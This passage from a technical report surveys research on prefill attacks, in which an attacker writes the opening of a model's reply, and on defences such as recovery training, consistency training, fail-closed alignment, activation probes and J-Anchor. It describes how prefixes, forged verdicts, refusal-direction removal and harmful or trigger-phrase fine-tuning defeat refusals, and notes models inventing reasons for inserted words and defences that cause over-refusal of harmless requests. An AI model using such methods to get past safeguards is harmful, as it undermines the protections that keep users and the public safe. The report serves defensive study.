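Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but prefilled the answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". The next user message asked whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. Claude Opus 4.1 typically called it an accident.

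Lindsey then repeated the test but changed the model's activations. To get a vector for the concept of bread, he recorded the activations after a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average activations for other words. He added this vector to the activations at the sentence, before the supplied answer. The visible conversation was the same, but Opus 4.1 now often accepted "bread" as intentional and made up a reason for having thought of it.

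The experiment covered 50 pairs of sentences and words. To test whether any disturbance would reduce the disavowals, Lindsey added the vector for a random other word, but the matching word's vector reduced them by more. Adding the matching vector after the supplied answer, at the follow-up question, did not have the same effect, so the model's reply to that question depended partly on what it had represented before the word appeared. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, to make sure that the vector had not overwritten what it read.

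This is the best evidence that detection can draw on more than style. But the effect appeared only when Lindsey changed certain layers, and it was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1. He describes such introspective abilities as highly unreliable. In a related experiment, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named a concept added to its activations only about 20% of the time, even under the best settings. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models can notice that something is unusual without reliably identifying what it is.

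### Harmful replies that models claim as their own

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) studied Lindsey's question in ten open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using 1,085 harmful prompts. Each model answered once normally and once after an adversarial prefix, and then had to say whether it had meant its reply.

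The main results cover only the prompts where the prefix changed whether the reply was safe. On average, the models said they had intended 25.3% of the prefilled replies. A model could get a low rate without recognising the attack if it disowned every reply, so Nguyen and colleagues subtract the rate for prefilled replies from the rate for normal ones and call the difference the recognition gap. The table shows five of the models.

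| Model | Normal replies claimed (%) | Prefilled replies claimed (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14.2 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.8 | 12.7 | 74.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2 | 8.9 | 34.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.4 | 23.4 | 4.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.9 | 77.1 | −9.2 |

Qwen3-4B claimed the fewest prefilled replies, but it also disowned most of its normal ones. Qwen3-14B appears to distinguish the two much better, with a gap of 74 points between the rates at which it claimed normal and prefilled replies. However, the prefilled replies were harmful, while the normal ones were presumably mostly refusals. The gap could therefore reflect disapproval of the content rather than recognition that the words were supplied. Wang and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using harmless questions.

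A control with harmless prefixes supports this explanation for the Qwen models. Nguyen and colleagues began the reply to each harmful prompt with an unrelated passage on a topic such as photosynthesis. Qwen3-14B described 84.1% of these replies as intended, nearly the same rate as for normal replies. But the two larger Gemma models described the irrelevant openings as unintended more often than their normal replies, so their answers depended on more than harmfulness.

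The wording of the question also mattered. When Nguyen and colleagues instead asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, the three larger Qwen models almost always answered no, with or without an adversarial prefix. So Qwen3-14B usually denied having meant a harmful reply, but also denied that anyone had tampered with it. The reasons models gave for disowning replies fit this pattern. Gemma models mostly cited a failure of their safety protocols, and Llama models mostly cited their policies. The researchers sorted the reasons into eight categories, none of which was outside interference, and only 0.4% of the 6,767 rejections didn't fit any of the eight.

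To test the link with refusal, the team removed the refusal direction from six models, using the same kind of weight editing as abliteration. The recognition gap shrank to within 6 points of zero in all six, in four of them mainly because the models claimed more of the prefilled replies as their own. Removing a random direction also closed part of the gap in some models, and in Qwen3-14B it had about as much effect as removing the refusal direction. The evidence is clearer for Gemma-3-27B. On the full set of prompts, removing the refusal direction reduced its gap from 13.1 to 2.4 points, whereas the gap averaged 17.6 points with random directions removed.

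By contrast, refusal seems to hinder the detection of concepts added to a model's activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing refusal directions improved this detection by about 50%. A model's ability to notice a change in its activations is therefore probably quite different from its tendency to disown a harmful reply.

### Self-detection as a defence

An attacker has no reason to ask a model who wrote the opening, so detection would protect the model during an attack only if it happened without being asked for, which it almost never does. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant message in ordinary conversations and tested 14 models. When asked for the probability of tampering, Opus 4.6 rated a replaced message as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. But when they asked the models only to continue the conversation,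 every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies.

A warning in the system prompt raised Opus 4.5's resistance to unwanted preferences by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on the kind of tampering, and its detection rate by 24 to 28 points. But in past-round conversations with no tampering, the warning also raised the share of replies that the researchers counted as resistance from 1% to 12%, so the model sometimes abandoned answers that were its own. The researchers tested the warning only on harmless choices, so its effect on harmful requests is unknown.

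A model's resistance to objectionable text does not seem to depend on detecting that the text was inserted. When Wang and colleagues used statements about seeking power and simple moral judgements instead of everyday choices, Opus 4.5's resistance to thinking tampering rose from 49% to 87%, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the tampering fell from 67% to 53%, close to chance. When it objected, it criticised the question or called its previous answer a mistake, and it almost never attributed the text to someone else. Claude Haiku 4.5, which resisted nearly every attack in Brůna and colleagues' tests, disowned only 37% of insertions even when they were written in pirate dialect, so its resistance probably has little to do with detection either.

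A service could ask the model about every reply before releasing it. More careful questioning improves detection. With time to reason, Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 96% on thinking tampering. The imitation tag probably explains much of that result, and the open models' answers about harmful replies were much less reliable.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained nine models to give better answers to the question about intent. The recognition gap widened in all six models with 8 billion or more parameters, but the improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering. The training also made most of the models more vulnerable to the original attack, raising its success rate on Gemma-3-27B by up to 28.6 percentage points. The researchers suggest this happened because the same weights produce both the harmful continuation and the later answer about it. They recommend checking replies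 with a separate safety system instead of relying on the model's own account.

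## Trials of defences built into training

Developers can directly train a model to be likely to refuse partway through a reply, and the model doesn't have to detect that someone else wrote the opening. Ordinary refusal training affects how often a model opens with a refusal, which is 99% of the time for the invented model from earlier in the report. A defence against prefilling has to reduce the 50% chance that this model's reply turns harmful after any other opening.

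### Practising the return to a refusal

Qi and colleagues also tried a remedy for shallow alignment, which they call safety recovery examples. Each one combines a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$ that cuts in abruptly, even if the result reads oddly. The training objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

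The first term rewards the model for producing the refusal after the harmful text. It covers only the refusal's tokens, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful text. The second term discourages changes in ordinary behaviour, using a harmless instruction $x'$ and the original model's own answer to it, $y'$. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2. Half the time $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100.

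If $k$ were always 0, the model would be trained to refuse only at the start of a reply. With $k = 30$, the refusal has to follow 30 tokens of a harmful answer, where a shallowly aligned model gives the first word of a refusal very little probability. The loss at that word is therefore large, which produces a strong update towards refusing at that point. Because $k$ varies, the model can't learn to refuse only at one fixed position.

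Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples. The requests did not overlap with the test set, and a different model had written the harmful answers used as test prefixes. The ASR fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with a 5-token harmful prefix, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with a 40-token one. The training also helped against attacks that supply no prefix. The ASR of GCG, the gradient search for an adversarial string, fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench. On HEx-PHI, the ASR of an attack that tries many sampling settings and keeps the most harmful reply fell from 54.9% to 11.3%.

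The researchers did not have Meta's alignment data, so they could only retrain a finished model. They think it would be better to include recovery examples from the start. They also warn that attackers may adapt.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, use the model's own normal behaviour as the target instead of a written refusal. Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way with and without some manipulation. If $P_0$ is the original model and $\hat{y}_{1:k}$ the prefix, their main loss is, in essence,

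$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} \text{KL}\big(P_0(\cdot \mid x),\ P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)$$

At each position in the prefix, this pulls the model towards the word it would have used to begin its reply to the request alone. For a harmful request, that word usually starts a refusal, so the effect should resemble recovery training. But the method also copies the original model's mistakes, so if $P_0$ would have complied without a prefix, the training target is compliance. The team added a small term that trains the model on stock refusals, to keep it from drifting towards compliance.

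For training, they wrote 23 prefixes for each ClearHarm request, following Struppek and colleagues' list of strategies. They measured the result with a prefill attack rate (PAR), which subtracts the compliance that would have occurred anyway:

$$\text{PAR} = C_{\text{prefix}} - C_{\text{plain}}$$

Here $C_{\text{prefix}}$ is the share of requests that the model grants after a prefix, and $C_{\text{plain}}$ is the share that it grants without one.

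On 50 pairs of requests and prefixes from AdvBench, the PAR fell from 52.0% to 0.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 36.0% to 0.0% on Gemma-3-27B. These are large drops, but each pair accounts for two percentage points. A PAR of zero also doesn't mean the model never complied, because the results table gives only the difference between the compliance rates with and without a prefix. A model that complies with 30% of harmful requests in both cases would also have a PAR of zero.

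Gautam and colleagues also tried matching the model's internal activations or attention patterns instead of its output. This gives no training signal for prefixes, because the comparison covers only the request's tokens, which come before the prefix and cannot attend to it. Their internal states are therefore identical with or without the prefix. Llama's PAR stayed at 46% to 50% with these methods. On Gemma, matching activations raised PAR from 36% to 80%, which the missing training signal doesn't explain.

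Training only on jailbreaks in the user's message helped much less than training on prefixes. In a separate test with ClearHarm prefixes, it reduced Gemma's PAR from 52% to 34%.

### Defences that never show the model a prefix

Some researchers have tried to make models resist prefixes by changing how they refuse. In many models, refusal depends heavily on one direction in the internal activations, the one that abliteration removes. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that six different jailbreak methods all weaken this direction. They try to give the model several independent ways to refuse. The term "fail-closed" comes from engineering, where it describes a system that denies access when part of it breaks.

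Their training runs for ten rounds. In each round, they find a direction whose removal stops the model refusing. They then remove it, along with those from earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse anyway. If the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the first $k$ directions, each activation $h$ becomes

$$h - Q_k Q_k^{\top} h$$

on harmful requests during training, so the model has to build its refusal from what is left. A second loss keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

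Coalson and Hong tested mainly with jailbreak prompts, but they also started five models' responses with the first 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeing sentence. Training lowered the average ASR for these prefills from 49.6% to 21.7%. After training, the rate was at most 5.5% on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. It was still between 83.5% and 87.5% on Llama-3-8B, which accounts for about four fifths of the remaining average.

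Jailbreak prompts succeeded against the same Llama-3-8B only 0.5% of the time on average. A model can therefore resist almost every attack on its input and still have little protection when an attacker writes the start of its response. This may be because the refusals in training all started at the first token, so the model learned several ways to begin a refusal but was not trained to refuse later in a response. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need explicit training on prefixes.

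In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to take on a character. They had Qwen3-Max, a large commercial model, invent a kind, honest and capable person and answer personality and values questionnaires as that person. Qwen3-Max then turned the questions into everyday situations, such as meeting the neighbours after a move. Refusals in the same voice made up a small part of the data. The training examples left out the character description, so the target model had to adopt the character as its default. The researchers hoped the character's values would guide the whole reply instead of only the opening.

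They compared this safe-role training with ordinary fine-tuning, which used general conversations and standard refusals to the same harmful requests. The table gives the ASR (%), averaged over three sets of requests, with one fixed agreeing sentence as the prefix.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safe-role training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B base | 75.9 | 65.1 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 70.4 | 42.6 | 16.5 |
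| Qwen2.5-3B base | 59.6 | 41.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 22.5 | 17.2 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2.0 | 6.7 | 1.9 |

On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the attack success rate was 2.03% before further training, 6.74% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.86% after safe-role training. Pang and colleagues highlight the difference between the two trained versions, but safe-role training hardly changed the original model's rate. On the other Instruct model, it increased the success rate. The researchers suggest that an instruction-tuned model already has a settled way of behaving, which the new character has to displace. The method looks useful for base models that have had no safety training, but there is little evidence so far that it improves a finished chat model.

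### Safety verdicts in the pretraining text

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) intervened during pretraining. They split each document into segments of up to about 100 words, used a small classifier to label each segment safe or unsafe, and inserted the label after the segment. Unsafe labels also included the type of problem, and the text ended there. The model therefore learns to label its own output every few sentences and to stop if the label is unsafe. Later chat training uses the same format. In principle, a prefix doesn't disable this mechanism, because the model is due to produce another label soon after it.

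Li and colleagues first tested the idea on small models in an invented medical world, where drugs have known effects. Asking what a drug does is legitimate, because patients need to know about side effects, but asking which drug would cause heart failure counts as harmful. The table shows how models with different pretraining data performed.

| Pretraining data | Prefill ASR (%) | Accuracy on safe questions (%) |
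|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6 | 73.5 |
| Every mention of a harmful effect removed | near 0 | 53.9 |
| Harmful statements removed, verdicts added | 7.6 | 75.0 |

The first row shows that removing harmful statements isn't enough. A model that has learned which drugs cause heart failure as a side effect can sometimes reverse the fact and answer the forbidden question. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings did even worse, with an ASR of 43.0%. Removing every mention of harmful effects stopped the attack, but the model lost much of its useful knowledge.

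The prefill test used two openings, one of which was a forged verdict that the text was safe, an obvious attack on this defence. The reported result is for the more successful opening.

The team then pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. A prefill attack succeeded less often against the model with verdicts than against either a standard model or SafeLM, a public model whose developers filtered and rewrote its pretraining data. These models are small by current standards. The approach also requires a classifier to label the whole corpus before training, so a developer can't simply add it to an existing model.

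### The cost to harmless requests

A model that refused everything would pass every prefill test, so prefill results mean little without a check on harmless requests. Qi and colleagues found that recovery training only slightly lowered Llama-2's win rate, from 51.8% to 49.5%, on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

Coalson and Hong got much worse results when they applied recovery training to five models. The table gives the percentage of 50 harmless XSTest requests that each model answered. These requests are designed to sound dangerous.

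| Model | Original | Recovery training | Fail-closed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 72 | 30 | 46 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 26 | 92 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98 | 40 | 88 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94 | 98 | 96 |

Recovery training also reduced Llama-3-8B's score for multi-turn conversation from 6.4 to 3.8 out of 10. Gemma-2-9B kept its scores for harmless requests and conversation, but its average accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 67.5% to 51.4%. The training also did little to protect Gemma-2-9B from jailbreak prompts, which still worked 39.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.5% before.

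This comparison favours fail-closed training, whose training data included 200 other XSTest requests. Qi and colleagues also developed their recipe on Llama-2, and its settings may not suit newer models. Even so, recovery training has greater drawbacks than the first trial suggested.

Pang and colleagues' experiments show the trade-off between robustness and compliance within a single method. When they trained Gemma-2-2B on only the questionnaires and refusals, prefix attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time, but the model fully complied with only 9.6% of XSTest's harmless requests. Adding the everyday situations raised these figures to 23.3% and 42.0%. Much of the first version's apparent robustness may therefore have come from refusing anything suspicious. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since on Llama-3.1-8B the same addition cut attack success from 26.6% to 16.5% and raised full compliance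 from 34.4% to 54.0%.

The other methods preserved general ability better. After safe-role training, no model's average score across nine tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by more than about 0.2 points. Consistency training lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 59.4% to 58.6%. Gautam and colleagues report no test of over-refusal for their prefill defence, which is a serious gap because the method trains a model to return to a refusal at every position.

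Training a model to abandon supplied text might also interfere with legitimate uses of prefilling, even if the model still answers harmless requests normally. For example, a programmer who supplies an opening brace to get JSON needs the model to continue from it. These XSTest comparisons can't measure such interference because the model writes its own opening in them.

### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

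Recovery training cut the attack success rate on Llama-2 from 42.1% to 2.8%. Safe-role training on Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached a lower rate, 1.86%, but the model started at 2.03%, so the training changed little. Comparing final rates is therefore misleading, and the trials also differ in what they tested.

| Trial | Prefixes in training | Prefixes in the test | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
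| Qi and colleagues | Harmful answers, up to 100 tokens | Harmful answers, 5 to 40 tokens | Highest harm score from GPT-4 |
| Gautam and colleagues | 23 per request | 50 request–prefix pairs from another dataset | Compliance minus compliance without a prefix |
| Coalson and Hong | None | Agreeing sentences, 5 to 25 tokens | Harmful reply, according to a classifier |
| Pang and colleagues | None | One fixed agreeing sentence | Harmful reply, according to a different classifier |

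Li and colleagues' figures are even harder to compare with these because they come from the invented medical world. Coalson and Hong had already applied recovery training to the same five models, so they could have made a direct comparison, but they report prefill results only for the original and fail-closed versions.

All four trials in the table included some new material in the test, but new requests are easier to handle than new kinds of prefix. Qi and colleagues trained and tested on the beginnings of harmful answers, so their results don't show how the model would respond to an imitated system message, the most successful strategy in Struppek and colleagues' study. Qi and colleagues' training examples also put the harmful text at the start of the reply, but Lyu and colleagues showed that an attacker can insert it after a refusal has begun.

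Protection weakened only slightly as prefixes grew longer, but the tests used only short prefixes. After recovery training, 2.8% of attacks succeeded with 5-token prefixes and 4.5% with 40-token prefixes. Both lengths are well within the 100 tokens that the model had seen in training. Fail-closed training gave stable results from 5 to 25 tokens on the models where it worked. An attacker can supply hundreds of tokens, though a very long prefix requires the attacker to know much of the answer already.

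The largest gap in these trials is in testing attackers who adapt to the defence. Qi and colleagues ran GCG directly against their trained models, as did Coalson and Hong. This is a fair test of adversarial strings in the user's message, but both teams used fixed text for prefixes. The forged verdict in Li and colleagues' test is closer to an adaptive attack, but it is a single guess. An attacker could study a recovery-trained model and tailor a prefix to it, as Struppek and colleagues did for GPT-OSS-120B, and could also make many attempts per request.

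### Attackers who can retrain the weights

Someone who can download the model can undo at least part of this training by fine-tuning it further. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned their recovery-trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful replies rose to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original model after the same fine-tuning. Another attack, which trained the model to comply whenever a secret phrase appeared, worked 80.0% of the time on the recovery-trained model and 90.9% on the original.

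Recovery training was much better at preventing accidental damage. Fine-tuning the original model to summarise chats, with no harmful examples, raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4%. After the same fine-tuning, the recovery-trained model's rate was 2.1%. This matters to companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because most of those customers don't want to remove the refusals.

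Such a company can also control how the fine-tuning works. Qi and colleagues propose multiplying the training signal from token $t$ by

$$w_t = 2\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At first the two models are identical, the logarithm is 0 and the weight is 1, so training proceeds normally. As fine-tuning makes a token more likely than it was in the aligned model, the weight falls and the push gets weaker. The researchers chose larger values of $\beta_t$ for the first five tokens, which holds the opening in place and leaves the rest of the reply fairly free to change. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the original Llama-2 gave harmful replies only 4.6% of the time.

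This protects a fine-tuning service, but someone with their own copy of the weights can use the ordinary training objective instead. It also protects only the opening of a response, which a prefilled prefix skips, so it can't replace recovery training.

Fail-closed training offers some resistance to abliteration. When Coalson and Hong removed a refusal direction from the activations of the original Llama-3-8B, the model gave harmful replies to over 90% of requests. After fail-closed training, the rate was 0% or 17%, depending on how they had found the direction. When they removed all ten directions identified during training, the rate was only 1%. But an attacker with the weights can also fine-tune the model on harmful answers, which doesn't require finding any direction.

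Li and colleagues report that their model resisted harmful fine-tuning better than a standard one, but they assume that the attacker can only use the company's interfaces for running and fine-tuning the model. Someone who controls the inference software could insert a safe verdict after every segment, or block the token for an unsafe verdict, without retraining the model.

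## Trials of defences applied during generation

A company that runs a model can also defend it without changing its weights, by adding text to the prompt or intervening during generation. Brůna and colleagues note that more providers now refuse assistant prefixes, but an attacker may still be able to deliver one through a schema or a forged turn.

### Examples in the prompt

The simplest defence is to add text to the prompt. A warning about tampering made Claude Opus 4.5 more resistant in the tests of prefill awareness, though only on harmless choices. Xue and colleagues instead placed several harmful questions with sample answers before the user's request, for the model to imitate. In one version, the answers were plain refusals. In another, they began by agreeing, then said "However" and refused, much like the recovery examples that Qi and colleagues used in training.

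The table gives attack success rates (%) on AdvBench with a six-token prefix, as scored by a language model.

| Model | No examples | Plain refusals | "However" refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 86.7 | 28.3 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.1 | 22.7 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9 | 22.3 | 1.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 92.5 | 93.7 | 15.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 95.4 | 93.3 | 63.1 |

Plain refusals did little on most models, probably because they only show how to start a refusal, and the attacker has already written the start of the response. The "however" examples worked much better, but their effect was less consistent on SorryBench, a test set that covers 45 kinds of unsafe request. They lowered the rate there from 69.6% to 18.2% on Falcon-7B, but only from 68.2% to 62.9% on Vicuna-7B. Xue and colleagues conclude that the method often depends on how closely the examples resemble the request. The method was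 also weak against combined attacks. On another test set, the rate for Vicuna-7B was 10% with a prefix alone and 72% to 78% when the attacker also added a jailbreak prompt.

The examples also made most of the models refuse many more harmless requests, and larger models did no better. Xue and colleagues call this the main obstacle to using the method.

### Reopening the assistant's turn

Other defences use information already in the model's internal state. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this state, to recognise harmful requests. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a short agreeing prefix cut refusals from 100% to 3%. Even when the model complied, its internal state had distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The probe's average score at the end of the prompt was 0.975 for the harmful requests the model then complied with and 0.055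 for harmless ones. The prefix comes after this point, so it cannot change the score.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that tries to make the model reconsider, partway through a reply, whether to refuse. It uses the assistant header, the template's marker that opens the assistant's turn, because refusal training has taught the model to make that decision there. At regular intervals, the software copies the conversation, inserts a new header after the text so far, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If they contain a refusal, the software returns it and ends the reply. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original. The researchers call this version "rethinking".

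A second version skips the extra writing. It inserts the header, reads the internal state $h$ at one of the header's tokens, and estimates the chance that the reply is harmful as

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. The weights $w$ and $b$ come from training on harmful and harmless replies, sampled every 25 tokens. Probes at the inserted header were over 99.5% accurate on held-out examples, and clearly better than probes at the last word of the reply.

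With 500 tokens of a harmful answer as the prefix, Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of requests on any of four test sets. A recovery-trained version refused 47% to 61%, the rethinking version 79% to 94%, and the probe version at least 99.7%. Recovery training had used prefixes of up to 100 tokens, so its protection weakens well beyond that length. Fifty steps of ordinary instruction training also cut the recovery-trained model's refusal rate with a 100-token prefix from 90% to 10%, while the probe still caught over 99% after 1,000 steps.

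The harmful replies used to train the probe and the prefixes used to test it both came from a jailbroken GPT model, so the probe might have learned that model's style. A later test by the developers of J-Anchor, a rival defence, makes this less likely. In that test, the same kind of probe let through at most 0.3% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B that used 500-token prefixes from a different model.

Zhang and colleagues report very little over-refusal. On XSTest's harmless requests, the probe raised a false alarm 0.4% of the time, compared with 6.2% for rethinking. These figures exclude the model's own refusals, which made up 14.0% of responses without any defence. Each probe check took about 25 milliseconds regardless of the reply's length, whereas a separate guard model took nearly 500 milliseconds to read 10,000 tokens.

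### How refusal fades during a forced prefix

Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, measured signals of refusal and harmfulness inside a model as it processed a forced prefix. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the average effect of a change in a middle layer's state on the model's final state at the current token and later ones. This shows which words the middle layer is making more likely. They built a refusal score from words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a harmfulness score from words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both scores are in standard deviations from the average for harmless text.

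Yang and colleagues applied one agreeing prefix to 572 harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, and 383 of the attacks succeeded. In the successful attacks, the average refusal score fell from 1.57 at the start of the prefix to 0.72 at the end, then averaged 0.23 as the model continued. The harmfulness score fell only from 1.55 to 1.30, then averaged 1.15. When attacks failed, the refusal score was still 1.66 at the end of the prefix. They call this pattern refusal-state erosion.

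The contrast is less clear when measured from the assistant header, just before the prefix. The harmfulness score there averaged 3.80 in the successful attacks, so most of its decline came before or at the first forced token. In the failed attacks, the two scores fell by almost the same amount from the header to the end of the prefix (1.89 for refusal and 1.81 for harmfulness). The comparison is rough because the header has its own harmless baseline. The harmfulness signal remains after the prefix but is much weaker.

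### The gate, the anchor and the correction

J-Anchor uses the scores at the assistant header, which the prefix cannot alter, to determine how strongly the model should refuse later.

1. A gate decides whether to intervene at all. At the header, the software takes the higher of the refusal and harmfulness scores in each of three layers and averages the results. If the average is 0.75 or less, the model answers normally.
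2. The scores at the header become the anchor. Refusal corresponds to several directions in the model's internal state, and each gets a target

$$z_i^{*} = \rho\,\max(z_{a,i},\ z_{a,H})$$

where $z_{a,i}$ is the anchor's refusal score in direction $i$, $z_{a,H}$ its harmfulness score, and $\rho$ a strength set to 2 or 3 depending on the model.

3. At each token of the prefix, the software compares the current refusal score $z_{t,i}$ with the target. If it is too low, the software adjusts the internal state $h_t$:

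$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \lVert h_t \rVert \sum_i \sigma_i\,\big[z_i^{*} - z_{t,i}\big]_+\,u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the refusal direction, $\sigma_i$ converts standard deviations back to the original scale, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The push increases with the size of the shortfall.

4. The corrections continue while the model writes, but only in directions where the refusal score has dropped below its value at the anchor.

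The target is well above the original level of refusal, although Yang and colleagues describe this as restoring refusal. With $\rho = 3$ and the average harmfulness score of 3.80 from the Llama measurements, the target would be at least 11.4. The method largely uses the model's recognition of harm to push it strongly towards refusing. When the researchers left harmfulness out of the target, the success rate of 500-token prefixes on Llama rose from at most 2.5% to between 31% and 44%.

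### Results with short and long prefixes

The main tests covered three models and three sets of harmful requests. A single short prefix succeeded 54.1% to 89.0% of the time without a defence and at most 3.8% of the time with J-Anchor. Prefixes of 500 tokens succeeded 83.0% to 94.0% of the time without a defence and at most 2.5% with J-Anchor. A fourth model, Qwen3-8B, did less well.

The table compares J-Anchor with both versions of Any-Depth Alignment, using attack success rates (%) on StrongREJECT.

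| Model | Prefix | No defence | Rethinking | Probe | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Short | 65.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 500 tokens | 90.4 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Short | 82.7 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 500 tokens | 92.3 | 0.3 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Short | 77.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 500 tokens | 91.7 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Short | 67.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
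| Qwen3-8B | 500 tokens | 90.7 | 14.7 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

All three defences stop most attacks, so the main argument for J-Anchor is that it interferes less with harmless requests. Whether it does depends on the judge. The next table gives the percentage of XSTest's harmless requests refused, first according to WildGuard, the main judge, and then DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Model | No defence | Rethinking | Probe | J-Anchor |
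|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6 / 6.8 | 40.8 / 11.6 | 8.4 / 6.8 | 7.6 / 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0 / 9.2 | 37.6 / 18.8 | 60.4 / 12.8 | 16.0 / 15.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.0 / 4.4 | 48.0 / 20.4 | 40.8 / 4.8 | 6.4 / 6.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0 / 2.8 | 25.6 / 12.4 | 21.2 / 3.2 | 5.6 / 5.2 |

WildGuard's over-refusal figures favour J-Anchor, but by DeepSeek's, the probe caused less over-refusal on all four models. The probe stops a reply partway, which may explain the difference if DeepSeek counts an unfinished answer as an attempt to help, even though the user loses the rest. Mathematics scores suggest that the probe cuts off some legitimate work. On Qwen3.5-4B, it lowered MATH500 accuracy from 92% to 80%, while J-Anchor lowered it to 90%. Yang and colleagues had to train their own probes for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 because Zhang and colleagues had released none for those models.

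J-Anchor's gate preserves performance on ordinary tasks. Without it, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 87% to 43% on Qwen3.5-4B (by exact matching, a stricter scoring method) and from 55% to 23% on Llama. Removing the gate had little effect on attack success.

### Other ways of steering the internal state

Researchers had already tried to prevent jailbreaks by adding a refusal direction to a model's activations, which is roughly the reverse of abliteration. Yang and colleagues compared J-Anchor with three such methods. Refusal Vector adds the same amount of the direction for every request, CAST adds it only when a request looks harmful, and AlphaSteer learns an adjustment that is meant to leave harmless requests unaffected.

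On StrongREJECT with 500-token prefixes, attacks still succeeded at least 77% of the time against each method on the three main models. Refusal Vector also raised Llama's over-refusal rate on XSTest from 7.6% to 60.8% and reduced its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84% to 4%. AlphaSteer may have been at a disadvantage on Gemma and Qwen because it has no official settings for them and the researchers adapted settings from other models.

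J-Anchor's advantage doesn't seem to come mainly from the Jacobian lens. Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler refusal direction, the difference between the model's average states for harmful and harmless requests. With similar anchored corrections, attacks using 500-token prefixes succeeded 1.6% to 4.5% of the time on the three main models, but 17.9% of the time on Qwen3-8B. They tuned this version partly on the test requests, which makes its results look somewhat better than they should.

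In a test with random directions, the corrections left 53% to 81% of the 500-token attacks working on Llama and the two Qwen models, but only 0.3% on Gemma 4, close to J-Anchor's 0%. The Gemma results are therefore poor evidence that refusal directions matter. Kwon found something similar in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where replacing the internal state at the start of the reply with the average state for harmless requests also brought refusals back to 100%, so disrupting the continuation was enough. Gemma 4 may be another model that defaults to refusing when its continuation is disrupted.

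### Attackers who know about the defence

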